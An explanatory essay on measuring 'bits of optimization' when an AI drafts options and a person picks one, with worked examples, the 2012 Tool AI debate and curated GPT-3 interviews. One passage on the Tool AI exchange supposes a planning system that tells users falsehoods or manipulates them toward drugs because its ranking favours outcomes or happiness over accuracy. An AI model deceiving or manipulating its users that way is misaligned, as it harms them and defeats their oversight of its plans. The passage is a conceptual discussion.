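# Which preference ordering to use when counting a human chooser's bits of optimization

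## How bits of optimization are counted, and why the count needs an ordering

Bits of optimization measure how far a process has pushed a result towards the better end of some ranking. One bit means that a result at least this good would have occurred about half the time without that process, and ten bits means it would have occurred about one time in a thousand. The unit can be applied to natural selection, an engineer or a chess program. It is harder to use when an AI searches for options and a person picks one, because the two may rank the results differently.

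Suppose a woman wants to decline an invitation to a friend's wedding and asks an AI system for help. The system drafts 200 messages and shows her four (the shortlist), and she sends one (the outcome). The system rejected 196 drafts that she never read, and she rejected three. If the message is good, how much of that is due to her?

### The definition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, proposed the measure in *Optimization* (2008) and restated it a month later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It takes two inputs. One is an ordering, a ranking of the possible outcomes from worse to better. The other is a reference distribution, the probabilities those outcomes would have if nobody searched or chose. Take every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one reached, add up their reference probabilities,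 and take minus the base-2 logarithm of the sum:

bits(x) = −log₂ P(y ≽ x)

Here x is the outcome reached, y is a random draw from the reference distribution, and ≽ means "at least as good as". A process that exerts 20 bits can hit a target that a random draw would hit about once in a million tries.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that reviews several such measures, gives an example in which someone reaches the second best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the probability is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits and the worst 0. If the ranking is reversed, the same outcome is seventh of eight. Seven outcomes are then at least as good, and the score falls to 0.19 bits, although nothing about the outcome or its history has changed.

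The formula uses only the order of the outcomes, not how much better one is than another. A second-best message therefore scores the same whether it is nearly perfect or barely tolerable, which the 2023 post describes as a weakness. The score also doesn't depend on effort, so a search that finds a given message after 20 drafts scores the same as one that needs 2,000. Yudkowsky reserved the word "intelligence" for optimization that is also efficient, and suggested dividing the bits by the resources used.

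The reference distribution is the harder of the two inputs to specify. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes it as the probabilities "in the absence of optimization", and notes that the count depends heavily on the baseline. A solution that seems obvious to a human earns few bits if the baseline is what humans come up with without trying, but many if the baseline is random noise. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default distribution is practically the whole problem, and asked how anyone knows that a taco is less likely to turn up in the desert than in Berkeley.

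That is a fair complaint against the measure as a general theory, but it matters less when a machine generates the options, since anyone with access to the machine can sample it and see what it produces. From here on, the reference distribution is therefore that of single options drawn from the AI's generator, with no ranking, shortlist or choice by the person. A different reference distribution would change every count. Against random strings of letters, for example, even the clumsiest of the 200 drafts would score hundreds of bits just for being English. Using the generator as the reference also means that the count includes only the search on top of it, not the skill it already has.

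### What chance alone scores

It takes no optimization to score above zero. Pick one of the eight outcomes blindly and the score averages 1.09 bits. With a hundred equally likely outcomes the average is 1.40, and as the ranking gets finer it settles at 1.44. The reason is that a blind draw lands in the top tenth of the distribution one time in ten and in the top half one time in two. The share p of the distribution that is at least as good as the draw is thus equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the average score is

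∫₀¹ −log₂ p dp = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits.

Doing nothing scores 1.44 bits on average, so a chooser's contribution has to be a gain over that. A single result can also mislead, because a blind draw reaches 3 bits or more one time in eight. Even a high score doesn't prove that anyone was optimizing. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described an optimizer that, if present, would be certain to reach at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome would then be evidence against its presence, even though chance reaches 10 bits or more only once in 1,024 tries.

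The baseline of 1.44 bits applies to a fine-grained ordering that ranks every pair, and cruder orderings have different baselines. If drafts are graded only "fine" or "not fine" and half are fine, a blind draw averages half a bit and the best possible choice scores one. If all eight outcomes tie, each scores 0 bits. If the ordering leaves all eight unranked, each is at least as good as only itself, so each scores 3 bits. In these last two cases a careful choice gains nothing over a blind one, which is correct because neither ordering ranks any outcome above another.

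With chance subtracted, the credit for the wedding message is split between the AI and the chooser. The AI's share, called search bits, is the average score of the shortlist minus the average score of a blind draw from the generator. The chooser's share, called selection bits, is the score of the option she picks minus the average score of the shortlist, which is the score she could expect from a blind pick among the four.

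Suppose that, under some ordering, the four drafts fall at the edge of the top 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and 1/64 of what the generator writes. They score 3, 4, 5 and 6 bits, an average of 4.5. Subtracting the 1.44 bits expected by chance gives the AI 3.06 search bits. The human chooser adds 1.5 selection bits if she sends the best draft and −1.5 if she sends the worst. If she sends the best, the search and selection bits sum to 4.56, which equals the message's 6 bits minus the 1.44 expected by chance.

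This way of splitting the credit is a convention. One could instead compare her pick with the draft that the AI ranked first, because the system would have sent that draft without her, and this would give different numbers. Under either convention, every term in the sum must use the same ordering, because if the search bits come from one ordering and the selection bits from another, the total no longer measures the improbability of anything.

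### Four candidate orderings

*Optimization* ranks outcomes by the optimization process's own "implicit or explicit preference ordering". With one optimizer, this gives a single ordering. When an AI searches and a person chooses, there are two optimizers, and a literal reading would use a separate ordering for each. Yudkowsky did not keep to the literal reading himself. His main example is a Toyota Corolla, a tiny target among all the ways of arranging the same atoms, and the ranking he uses is "ours", meaning that of people who want a car that runs, regardless of what Toyota's designers wanted.

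Four orderings are serious candidates for the wedding message.

The chooser's momentary preferences are the ordering shown by what she picks or rates highly at the time. For example, she likes the warm draft that blames a work trip. This ordering is attractive because her clicks leave a record that anyone can look up.

Her considered interests are the ordering she would endorse after reflection, with better information, or once she knew the consequences. The work trip is made up, the friend may well find out, and a week later she might wish she had sent the plainer draft. People choose this ordering because someone who asks for help usually wants the matter to go well, not just to like the answer.

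The designer's objective is the ordering that the builders say the system should serve, for instance that drafts should be honest and useful to the person sending them. It is appealing because the builders have stated it publicly, so others can hold them to it.

The training objective is the score that the builders used to train the AI, or that the AI uses to rank its candidates, such as a prediction of how users will rate a draft. The argument for ordering the drafts by this score is that it guided the search and is defined for all 200 drafts, including those the woman never saw.

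Some counts use no ordering. The KL divergence, for example, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, but not whether the move was an improvement. People have long argued over which of the chooser's own two orderings to use, and there is evidence on both sides.

### Reading an ordering off behaviour

The chooser has not written her ordering down, so someone has to infer it, and the obvious evidence is what she picks. The problem is that an ordering made up after the event can give any outcome the maximum score. Yudkowsky gives an example in *Measuring Optimization Power*, where 30 coin flips produce a random-looking string. He asks how you know that no mind wanted that string. If the ordering ranks it first, the result scores 30 bits.

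He answered with a message-length test, under which a statement of what a mind wants and how powerful it is must shorten the total description of what one goes on to observe. The coin fails this test because specifying an ordering with that one string on top takes about 30 bits, as many as stating the string itself. In his view, some of the evidence is used to infer the ordering and some to infer the power, and the two together must then predict enough to justify supposing that a mind is at work. There must also be no better account that leaves out wanting. A coin that always comes up heads fails this condition, because its behavior can be fully described without saying that it wants heads.

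In a comment on *Optimization*, the economist Robin Hanson said that without a narrow prior on possible preferences, we might explain any behaviour as optimizing some preferences, though this seemed to cause little trouble in practice. Yudkowsky replied that most things we usefully call optimizers keep their preferences for longer than we observe them, and that things of the same class, such as humans, often have similar preferences.

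That reassurance is weaker for a person choosing from a shortlist. She may write one message of this kind in ten years, so there is no series of choices from which to infer her preferences. If we infer the ordering from the pick we want to assess, her selection bits are always at their maximum, because whichever of the four drafts she sent counts as the best. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* noticed the same circularity in defining a utility function from a system's typical behaviour and then measuring the system's optimization against it. Momentary preferences are useful as a standard only if we infer them from something other than that pick, perhaps her choices on other occasions or other people's ratings of the same drafts.

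Some behaviour yields no ordering. Yudkowsky gives the example of three gene variants where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. He wrote that a process that goes round such a loop is not optimizing unless the stages along the way are valuable in themselves. One commenter, Lara Foster, suspected that people often rank things in circles. Another pointed out that a prisoner whose jailer offers food, water or a good book every few hours will not pick the same thing each time, and is not being inconsistent. Circular preferences and changing needs can look identical in a list of choices unless the list also records circumstances, such as whether the prisoner has just eaten.

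### The exchange over Tool AI

Much of this came up in a 2012 dispute about AI systems that show plans and leave the acting to people. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the institute for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His model of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one for the user to follow, adjust or ignore. In Karnofsky's scheme, both tools and agents first calculate the action A that would maximize some parameter P. An agent then carries out A, while a tool describes A and its likely effects to the user, along with other actions that score well.

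Either way, P ranks the routes before the user sees any of them. If we measure her decision by P, relative to the top-ranked action A, her contribution can never be positive, because accepting A adds nothing and any other choice scores the same or lower. For example, a driver who rejects the fastest route because her child gets carsick on it has made the outcome worse according to P. Counting her choice as an improvement requires a different ordering.

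Yudkowsky had argued that even a system that only answers questions must pick its answers from all possible responses, and so must hit a narrow target. Karnofsky quoted the passage, which also appears in the repost *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), and found it vague. Yudkowsky's longer answer, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), discussed how such a system would rank its options. Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a short program that builds a utility function from the user's request, goes through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each and reports the one with the highest utility. Yudkowsky objected that no real planner can go through every action. Route planners use shortcuts such as A*, a search method that tries promising paths first, and its faster versions guarantee only a path within a known factor of the best. On harder problems, the plan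 that reaches the user depends both on the utility function and on which answers the algorithm can easily generate.

He then varied the ordering to see what the user would get. One ordering ranks the system's reports by how accurate the user's resulting beliefs are. A commenter, Viliam Bur, had imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and gets a highly reliable report that death is near and unavoidable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. If the system instead ranks reports by how good the final result is and gives no weight to accuracy, it might tell the user something false because acting on the falsehood leads to what the system defines as good. If it ranks them by the user's happiness, there is pressure to talk the user into taking drugs. In all three cases, the user reads the report and makes up her own mind.

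Karnofsky replied in the comments with a procedure. A person has the program print its plan, questions it about the consequences, adjusts the utility function if the plan looks destructive, and repeats these steps until the plan looks safe. She then carries out the plan by other means. Besides choosing, she changes the ordering that produces the next set of options, and selection bits as defined above don't include that contribution.

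Yudkowsky thought the procedure left the hardest part unspecified, since the program still needs a standard of "optimal" by which to compute the best plan. He also doubted that questions about consequences would be enough, because to give a useful answer the system has to know which effects the user cares about. He imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. If the descriptions leave out the music, the plans look the same to the person choosing. The chooser's momentary preferences then rank the plans equally, even though their considered interests favor the one that spares the collection, and they can't identify the better plan however carefully they compare the descriptions.

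Karnofsky replied that software developers solve this sort of problem all the time, and that a driver can see what a route involves from the map on the screen. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and the reasons for its predictions would be much harder to make out. Each has a point, but about different cases. A driver can check most of what matters to her on a map, while almost nobody can check by eye whether a proposed protein will fold as the system predicts.

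Neither of them put a number on the person's part. Yudkowsky wrote that he had given substantial thought to "what is being gained, and how much is being gained" when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but had not made much progress toward a precise answer.

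## One choice from 1,024 drafts, counted under different orderings

In a simple enough case, we can calculate the person's contribution with arithmetic alone. Suppose the AI writes 1,024 versions of the message declining the wedding invitation. It shows the woman the eight that rank highest on its training objective, and she sends one. Nobody has run this experiment, so all the figures are calculated.

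Narrowing 1,024 drafts to eight keeps one in 128, which is 7 bits, and choosing one of those eight is 3 bits. The 7 bits are counted under the AI's ordering and the 3 bits under the woman's, so we shouldn't conclude that the AI did 7 bits of the work and she did 3. Neither number measures whether the message is any good.

### Judging the result by one ordering

We have to pick one ordering, which we'll call the evaluating ordering, and score everything by it. It could be any of the four candidates, such as the woman's considered interests. Assume that it ranks all 1,024 drafts without ties, and that the reference distribution is a random draw from them. The draft in place r then scores log₂(1,024/r) bits, which is 10 for the best draft, 9 for the second best and 0 for the worst. For now, assume also that the woman picks by the evaluating ordering and makes no mistakes.

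The best of 1,024 drafts scores 10 bits, but a random draft averages 1.44, so search and selection together can add at most 8.56 bits. An earlier version of *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* (2026), a paper on a system that has to pick the right item out of a large pool, gave the ceiling for N items as log₂ N. That is about 1.44 bits too high because it doesn't subtract the average for a random pick.

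The result depends on how the AI's ordering relates to the evaluating ordering. If the two are identical, the shortlist holds the eight best drafts, which score 10, 9, 8.42, 8, 7.68, 7.42, 7.19 and 7 bits, an average of 8.09. The woman sends the one that scores 10.

If the two orderings are unrelated, the shortlist is no better than eight drafts drawn at random, so a random shortlisted draft again averages 1.44 bits. The woman still picks the best of the eight. In a very large pool, the best of k random drafts averages (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k)/ln 2 bits, which is 3.92 for eight drafts. With only 1,024 drafts in the pool, the average is 3.89.

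If the AI's ordering is the exact reverse, the shortlist holds the eight worst drafts, in places 1,017 to 1,024. They average 0.005 bits, and the best of them scores 0.01.

| AI's ordering, relative to the evaluating ordering | Random draft | Random shortlisted draft | Final pick | Search bits | Selection bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.44 | 8.09 | 10 | 6.65 | 1.91 |
| Unrelated | 1.44 | 1.44 | 3.89 | 0 | 2.45 |
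| Reversed | 1.44 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −1.43 | 0.005 |

In all three rows, the AI reached the top 1/128 of its own ordering and the woman took her favourite of eight drafts. Yet the search bits range from 6.65 down to −1.43, and her selection bits from 2.45 down to almost zero. She contributes most when the AI's ordering is unrelated to hers, because the eight drafts then differ widely in quality. Her skill hardly matters when the AI shows her the eight worst drafts.

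The table also shows that the measure is lopsided. A search in exactly the wrong direction lowers the score by only 1.43 bits, while one in the right direction raises it by 6.65, because scores can't fall below zero and the whole bottom half of the pool lies between 0 and 1 bit. A draft that ends the friendship may score almost the same as one that is just dull. To measure how strongly the reversed search optimized, one has to reverse the evaluating ordering too, and the same shortlist then averages 8.09 bits.

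### When the woman picks by something else

The woman might instead pick by momentary preferences that are unrelated to the evaluating ordering. For example, she might choose the draft with the best joke when jokes make no difference to how the friend takes the news. Her pick is then the best of the eight by her momentary preferences, but under the evaluating ordering it is no better on average than a random shortlisted draft. It scores 8.09, 1.44 or 0.005 bits, depending on the AI's ordering, and her selection bits are zero in every row.

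She can also do worse than chance. If her momentary preferences reverse the evaluating ordering and the AI's ordering matches it, she sends the eighth-best draft of the 1,024. It scores 7 bits, which is 1.09 bits less than the average for a random pick from the AI's shortlist. The message is still very good, but only because of the AI's search.

Most people fall between these extremes, choosing by roughly the right ordering but sometimes making mistakes. For them, a shortlist that follows their own ordering is not always the most useful one. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alice, a driver with three possible routes. Her true ranking is 1, 2, 3, but one time in ten she puts route 2 ahead of route 1. She can still make this mistake if the map shows her routes 1 and 2, but she always takes the best route if it shows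 her routes 1 and 3.

We score each shortlist in bits by Alice's true ordering, with the three routes equally likely by default. For the shortlist of routes 1 and 2, the search contributes 0.36 bits and Alice's selection adds 0.40, for a total of 0.76. For the shortlist of routes 1 and 3, the search contributes only 0.07 bits, but her selection adds 0.79, for a total of 0.86. The second search scores worse on its own but leads to a better result because it gives Alice an easier choice.

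Song and colleagues prove a general version of this. If only one item has any value to the person, the best algorithm ranks that item first and all the others in reverse order. Search bits alone are therefore a poor guide to which shortlist a fallible person should see. But misplacing the favourite always does harm, and so does swapping items near the top when the person's judgment is very noisy, so the result doesn't justify AI systems whose orderings differ arbitrarily from their users'.

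The person's judgment also has to be independent of the AI's. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, studied an algorithm and a person who both try to find the best of n items, each with some random error. If the two are equally accurate, their errors are independent, and the algorithm shows the person two items, they find the best item more often together than either would alone. If the algorithm's ordering sways the person, the pattern reverses and they do worse together. A woman who favors whichever draft comes first is partly repeating the AI's ranking, including its mistakes.

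### Why 7 and 3 make 10

The sum 7 + 3 = 10 is valid, even though it mixes two orderings. Let A be the set of eight shortlisted drafts, and let B be the set of drafts that the woman likes at least as much as the one she sends. She sends her favourite of the eight, so exactly one draft belongs to both sets. By the chain rule of probability,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 1/128 × 1/8 = 1/1,024

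Taking minus the base-2 logarithm turns the product into a sum:

7 bits + 3 bits = 10 bits

The rule holds for any two sets, whatever orderings they come from, so we learn very little from the total. It is 10 bits in every row of the table, while the gain over a random draft is 8.56 bits in the first row, 2.45 in the second and −1.43 in the third. Any process that narrows 1,024 drafts to one totals 10 bits, even a pair of lotteries in which the first draws eight drafts and the second draws one of those eight.

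The second term has to be conditional on the first, because otherwise the total can exceed the 10 bits it takes to single out one draft in 1,024. Suppose the AI's ordering is unrelated to the woman's, and the draft she sends is her 64th favourite of all 1,024, which is close to the typical result. Her ordering alone puts that draft in the top 1/16, which is 4 bits, and adding the AI's 7 gives 11. If the two orderings are identical, she sends her favourite of all the drafts, which scores 10 bits, and the total is 17.

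The error comes from counting the overlap between the two sets twice. Its size is

log₂ [P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))]

which is 1 bit in the unrelated example and 7 bits when the orderings are identical. When they are reversed it is about −3 bits, because the drafts that rank high with the AI are rarer among those the woman likes. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed the average of a similar quantity as a kind of mutual information relative to an ordering, for outcomes that consist of two parts. It could be a useful measure of how far two target sets coincide, but it says nothing about whether either target was worth hitting.

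### Who gets the credit depends on where the count starts

The chain rule also works in the other order, as P(B) × P(A given B). In the unrelated example, the woman likes 64 drafts at least as much as the one she sends. Narrowing the 1,024 drafts to those 64 takes 4 bits. Only one of the 64 is on the AI's shortlist, and singling it out takes another 6 bits. The total is still 10 bits, but the woman's share has risen from 3 to 4 and the AI's has fallen from 7 to 6.

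The other two cases are more extreme. If the orderings are identical, starting with the woman gives her all 10 bits and the AI none, since her favourite of all 1,024 drafts is certain to be on the shortlist. If one is the reverse of the other, she gets 0.01 bits and the AI gets 9.99.

Using a single evaluating ordering doesn't remove this ambiguity. The table counts search and selection bits starting with the AI, but we could equally start with the woman. If she chooses from eight random drafts, she raises the expected score from 1.44 to 3.89 bits, a gain of 2.45. We would then measure how the score changes when the AI's eight drafts replace the random eight.

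| AI's ordering | Search bits, AI first | Selection bits, AI first | Search bits, woman first | Selection bits, woman first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 6.65 | 1.91 | 6.11 | 2.45 | 8.56 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 2.45 | 0 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Reversed | −1.43 | 0.005 | −3.88 | 2.45 | −1.43 |

The two counts agree when the AI's ordering is unrelated to the evaluating ordering, and differ by about half a bit when the two orderings are identical. When the AI's ordering is reversed, the counts give quite different results. In the count that starts with the AI, the search did moderate harm and the woman's choice made no difference. In the count that starts with the woman, she chose well, but the search more than cancelled her gain.

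Both accounts are correct, because they compare the result with different alternatives. Starting with the AI follows the order of events and shows what her choice added to the shortlist she got. If she is deciding whether to use this AI, she should start with herself, because that compares its shortlist with eight unranked drafts from which she would also have chosen. Averaging the two counts, as the Shapley value in game theory does, would treat both contributors alike. In the first row, it would give the AI 6.38 bits and the woman 2.18. Choosing to ignore the order of events in this way also needs a reason.

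### Can the AI's 7 bits be set beside the woman's 3?

Even if the sum of the two numbers means little, they might still be comparable. Both are measured in bits, and a score of 7 bits always means a place in the top 1/128, whether the ordering is the training objective or the woman's considered interests.

If neither ordering has ties, a random choice is exactly as likely to score seven bits under the AI's ordering as under the woman's. Also, no one can raise a score by exaggerating how much they care.

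The p-value is a close parallel in statistics. It is the probability of a test result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis under test is true. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* made the comparison as a criticism, but Rafi and Greenland (2020) recommend the same arithmetic in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, converting p-values to bits by taking −log₂ p. They call the scale absolute because it can be calibrated against coin tosses. A result of 4 bits is as surprising as four heads in a row from a fair coin, whatever the subject of the study.

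They also compare bits across hypotheses. In a study of antidepressants in pregnancy and autism in the child, they calculated 4.31 bits of information against the hypothesis of no association and 1.42 bits against a doubling of the rate. The data were therefore more compatible with a doubling than with no association. If that comparison makes sense, why should comparing bits across two orderings of the same drafts fail?

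Rafi and Greenland explain that the number of bits refers to one particular test with its background assumptions, and that it measures information against a hypothesis, never in support of one. For the drafts, the hypothesis is that nobody searched or chose. A high score on the training objective is evidence against that hypothesis, but it does not support the idea that the woman is better off. Also, both of their numbers for the antidepressant study concern the ratio of autism rates, while a predicted user rating and the fate of a friendship are different things.

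*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that an ordering ignores the size of differences, which becomes a problem when chance is involved. Suppose the woman can have her second-best draft for certain, or an even chance of her best or third-best. The ordering alone can't settle which she should take. Averaging the bits favors the gamble, at 9.21 bits against 9, but it treats the step from second to first place as worth exactly one bit, as much as the step from last place to the middle of the pool. If her two best drafts are almost equally good and the third would offend her friend, she should take the certain one.

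The expected bits in the tables above depend on the same assumption. They are valid averages of how improbable the results are, but we would need more information about the drafts to treat them as averages of how good the results are.

### The same problem between people and moral theories

Economists and philosophers have long worked on a version of this problem. A utility function can represent one person's preferences, including the sizes of the differences between options, but its unit is arbitrary. For example, Alice's and Bob's utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that the difference between coffee and tea is twice as great for Alice as the difference between beer and vodka is for Bob (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020, *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*). Coakley (2015), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*,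 lists a related worry among sceptics, that what we know about each individual is compatible with a range of welfare numbers. Someone torn between two moral theories faces the same difficulty, since each theory has its own scale for the strength of reasons for an action.

One response is to rescale the functions until they share some statistical property. The simplest method, the zero-one rule, gives every function the same maximum and minimum. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject it using the example of Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. The zero-one rule makes the lie as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. Under that rule, Sophie should tell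 the truth, even if she were only 0.000001% confident in the absolutist theory.

They argue that normalization should give theories "equal say", meaning equal influence at equal confidence, and that equalizing variance is the best way to do this. In effect, this compares options by how many standard deviations they lie above or below a theory's average. One of their arguments is geometric. A theory that rates all options equally has no influence on a decision, and any other theory's distance from it is proportional to that other theory's standard deviation. The conclusion depends on using the ordinary measure of distance, and other measures lead back to the zero-one rule or to a third method. Stuart Armstrong, who worked with them on the problem, wrote in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the work failed in a certain sense, because no method was clearly the best.

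Bits avoid this dispute over rescaling. Every ordering without ties assigns the same 1,024 scores, from 10 down to 0, and only changes which draft gets which score. The maximum, minimum, average and variance are therefore the same under every such ordering, so none of the rival methods would rescale the scores. Percentiles are close to the best option for anyone who wants to give two orderings an equal say and knows only the rankings.

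The agreement has a drawback, because bits count only a draft's rank and ignore how much better it is than the others. If the quality of the drafts follows a bell curve, the top 1/1,024 begins about 3.1 standard deviations above the average. If the drafts form two equal groups, honest and dishonest, with hardly any differences within each, the best draft is only one standard deviation above the average. The best draft scores 10 bits in both cases. Percentiles and standard deviations rank two achievements the same way when the qualities being measured have the same distribution, but nobody has shown that this is true of a training score and a woman's considered interests.

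Counting bits also treats every decision as equally important. The best of 1,024 lunch orders scores 10 bits, and so does the best of 1,024 messages to a friend the chooser may lose. Counting bits within one pool of drafts is what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a "narrow" method, because it rescales within each decision. They prefer "broad" methods, which rescale once across all the decisions a person might face. A broad method can reflect the fact that a lie matters little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian. The drawback, as they acknowledge, is that one would often have very little idea where a given option falls among all possible options, a difficulty that counting within one pool avoids.

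Any such method also depends on which options it counts. Adding 1,024 terrible drafts to the pool gives each original draft exactly one more bit, although none has improved. Armstrong notes a similar weakness in methods for combining utility functions. A method's results can depend on irrelevant alternatives if it never picks an option that is worse for someone and better for no one, and doesn't simply follow one function throughout.

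The purpose of the comparison also matters. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish the claim that two scales match from the proposal to treat them as matching, either for fairness or because there is no fact about whether they match. Using percentiles is defensible as a proposal of this kind. Between two people, fairness is a good reason to adopt it, since neither should get their way just by having more extreme preferences. The reason is weaker between two moral theories because, according to an objection they discuss, one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. It is weaker still between a woman and a training score, since nobody is wronged if we disregard the AI's 7 bits because they did not help her.

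## Picking passages of GPT-3 text: counting selection without an ordering

KL divergence can be calculated without knowing which drafts are better, and a forum reader once proposed using it for a real case of a person choosing among an AI's outputs. In *I wanted to interview Eliezer Yudkowsky but he's busy so I …*, a LessWrong user called lsusr published a conversation with a simulated Yudkowsky. lsusr wrote the questions, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, wrote the answers. lsusr often generated several answers and kept the best, but disclosed this only in a note added later.

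One reader had been impressed by how coherent the answers were and felt misled on learning that a person had helped. Another asked whether each answer was the best of 2, 10 or 100, because without that number nobody could tell how good GPT-3 was. lsusr hadn't counted but said the number was "rarely more than 10" and never close to 100, and that sometimes the first answer was good enough.

lsusr hadn't kept the rejected answers either, but generated five new ones to each of two questions and posted them unselected. One question was about a shift from listing cognitive biases to finding tools for seeking the truth. Of the five answers, one was just "Yes" and another wandered off into recommending a book. The published answer had welcomed the shift and called the biases temporary scaffolding.

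### One bit for each half

The reader who proposed KL divergence wanted to compare the answers that end up in blog posts with those GPT-3 would write unaided. If P(x) is the probability that answer x gets published and Q(x) the probability that GPT-3 writes it without help, the divergence is

KL = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)]

It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it grows as the curator (the person who picks) favors answers GPT-3 rarely writes.

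The reader's protocol starts with everything GPT-3 might write next and splits it into two halves of equal probability. The curator can either pick a half or let a coin flip decide. Picking a half counts as 1 bit because it doubles the probability of every answer in that half, and log₂ 2 is 1. A coin flip counts as 0 bits because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The curator then splits the remaining half and decides again. Three picks leave one eighth of the original distribution and add up to 3 bits.

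Nobody can inspect half of all possible paragraphs, so the reader also gave a practical version. For 2 bits, the curator generates three paragraphs and then either picks one or goes back to the previous position. Naming one of these four options takes 2 bits. But the number of bits needed to name an option is usually larger than the KL divergence.

### Three counts for the best of eight

Suppose the curator generates k answers, keeps the favorite, and never has a tie. Let u be the share of GPT-3's possible answers that the curator likes less than a given one. For an unselected answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of k lies below a given u only if all k answers do, which has probability uᵏ, so its density is kuᵏ⁻¹. This density is also the ratio P/Q, because the unselected density is 1 everywhere. The average of ln u for the best of k is −1/k, so

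KL = log₂ k + (k − 1) × (average of log₂ u) = log₂ k − (k − 1)/(k ln 2)

For eight answers this is 3 − 1.26 = 1.74 bits. The table compares this figure with the bits needed to identify the answer the curator kept, and with the selection bits (the gain over a random draw) under the curator's own ordering.

| Answers generated | Identity of the pick | KL divergence | Gain under the curator's ordering |
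|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.74 | 2.48 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 5.22 | 6.04 |

The gap between 3 and 1.74 bits comes from the rejected answers. Someone who sees all eight answers and knows which one the curator kept has 3 bits of evidence that the choice wasn't blind. A reader who sees only the published answer has 1.74 bits on average. The other 1.26 bits come from knowing that all seven rejected answers were worse. If GPT-3 writes the same sentence eight times, identifying the copy the curator kept still takes 3 bits, but the divergence is zero because the choice makes no difference to the text.

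The gain is larger than the divergence because the gain has no upper limit. Keeping the best of eight answers makes no answer more than eight times as likely as before, so no answer can count for more than log₂ 8 = 3 bits in the average that defines the divergence. But a lucky pick from the top thousandth of the distribution scores about 10 bits on the curator's ordering.

The two counts agree if the curator uses the halving protocol and picks the better half three times. The result then always comes from the top eighth, and both the divergence and the gain are 3 bits. By contrast, the best of eight random answers falls outside the top eighth 34% of the time.

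### What the curator would have done

lsusr's remark that the first answer sometimes worked suggests a different rule, which is to keep generating until an answer is good enough. If one answer in four is good enough, the published answers are GPT-3's own distribution cut down to that quarter, and the divergence is exactly 2 bits. It is 2 bits whether the curator stops at the first try or the tenth. A curator with this standard would need more than ten tries about 6% of the time, which fits "rarely". The best of ten comes to almost the same, 2.02 bits. The interview has about twenty answers, and the divergences of successive answers add up, so a rough estimate for the whole is 40 bits.

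That estimate leaves out changes to the prompts, which lsusr considered more important than rejecting answers. A new prompt changes the distribution of GPT-3's answers. If we take the final prompt as the baseline, we don't count the work of finding it. Taking the original prompt as the baseline instead might make the published answer look extremely improbable. lsusr also cut some answers short, regenerated the second half of others, and edited out a passage in which a simulated Robin Hanson interrupted.

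The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) described how Janus, a pseudonymous employee of the AI alignment startup Conjecture, got GPT-3 to write stories whose characters slowly realize that some kind of fiction engine is writing them. Janus usually reported the bits of selection, counting 2 bits for picking one paragraph out of four.

One reader objected that such a count misses the branches a curator explores and abandons. Suppose someone reaches a good text with 4 bits of choices, looks through a hundred alternatives, finds nothing better and publishes the original. Another reader replied that Janus's bits did count the process. KL divergence supports the objection if the curator would have published any better alternative. The published text is then the best of about a hundred, which is over 5 bits, even though it was the early version. The divergence depends on the curator's rule for choosing,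 so we can't calculate it from a single published text.

### A careful pick and a perverse one

KL divergence does make search and selection comparable in one respect. We can measure how far the AI's shortlist moved the distribution from the generator's, and then how far the person's choice moved it from the shortlist's, without knowing what either was selecting for. In the example of 1,024 drafts, the 7 and 3 bits were the sizes of these two shifts within a fixed pool.

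If lsusr had kept the worst of every eight answers instead of the best, the divergence would still be 1.74 bits, because the derivation is the same with u replaced by 1 − u. It would also be 1.74 bits for a curator who kept the answer with the fewest commas. Under an ordering that ranks answers by how well they imitate Yudkowsky, keeping the best answer gains 2.48 bits, keeping the worst loses 1.26, and keeping the one with the fewest commas gains nothing if commas have no bearing on the imitation.

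This is less of a problem for the question the protocol was meant to answer. Readers already admired the interview and wanted to know how much a person had intervened to produce it, so the divergence only had to measure the intervention, not the interview's quality.

The figure of 1.74 bits also depends on the curator's taste staying the same. If the curator picks the most sensible answer half the time and the least sensible the other half, the published answers as a group diverge from GPT-3's by only about 0.75 bits, because the two kinds of choice partly cancel out.

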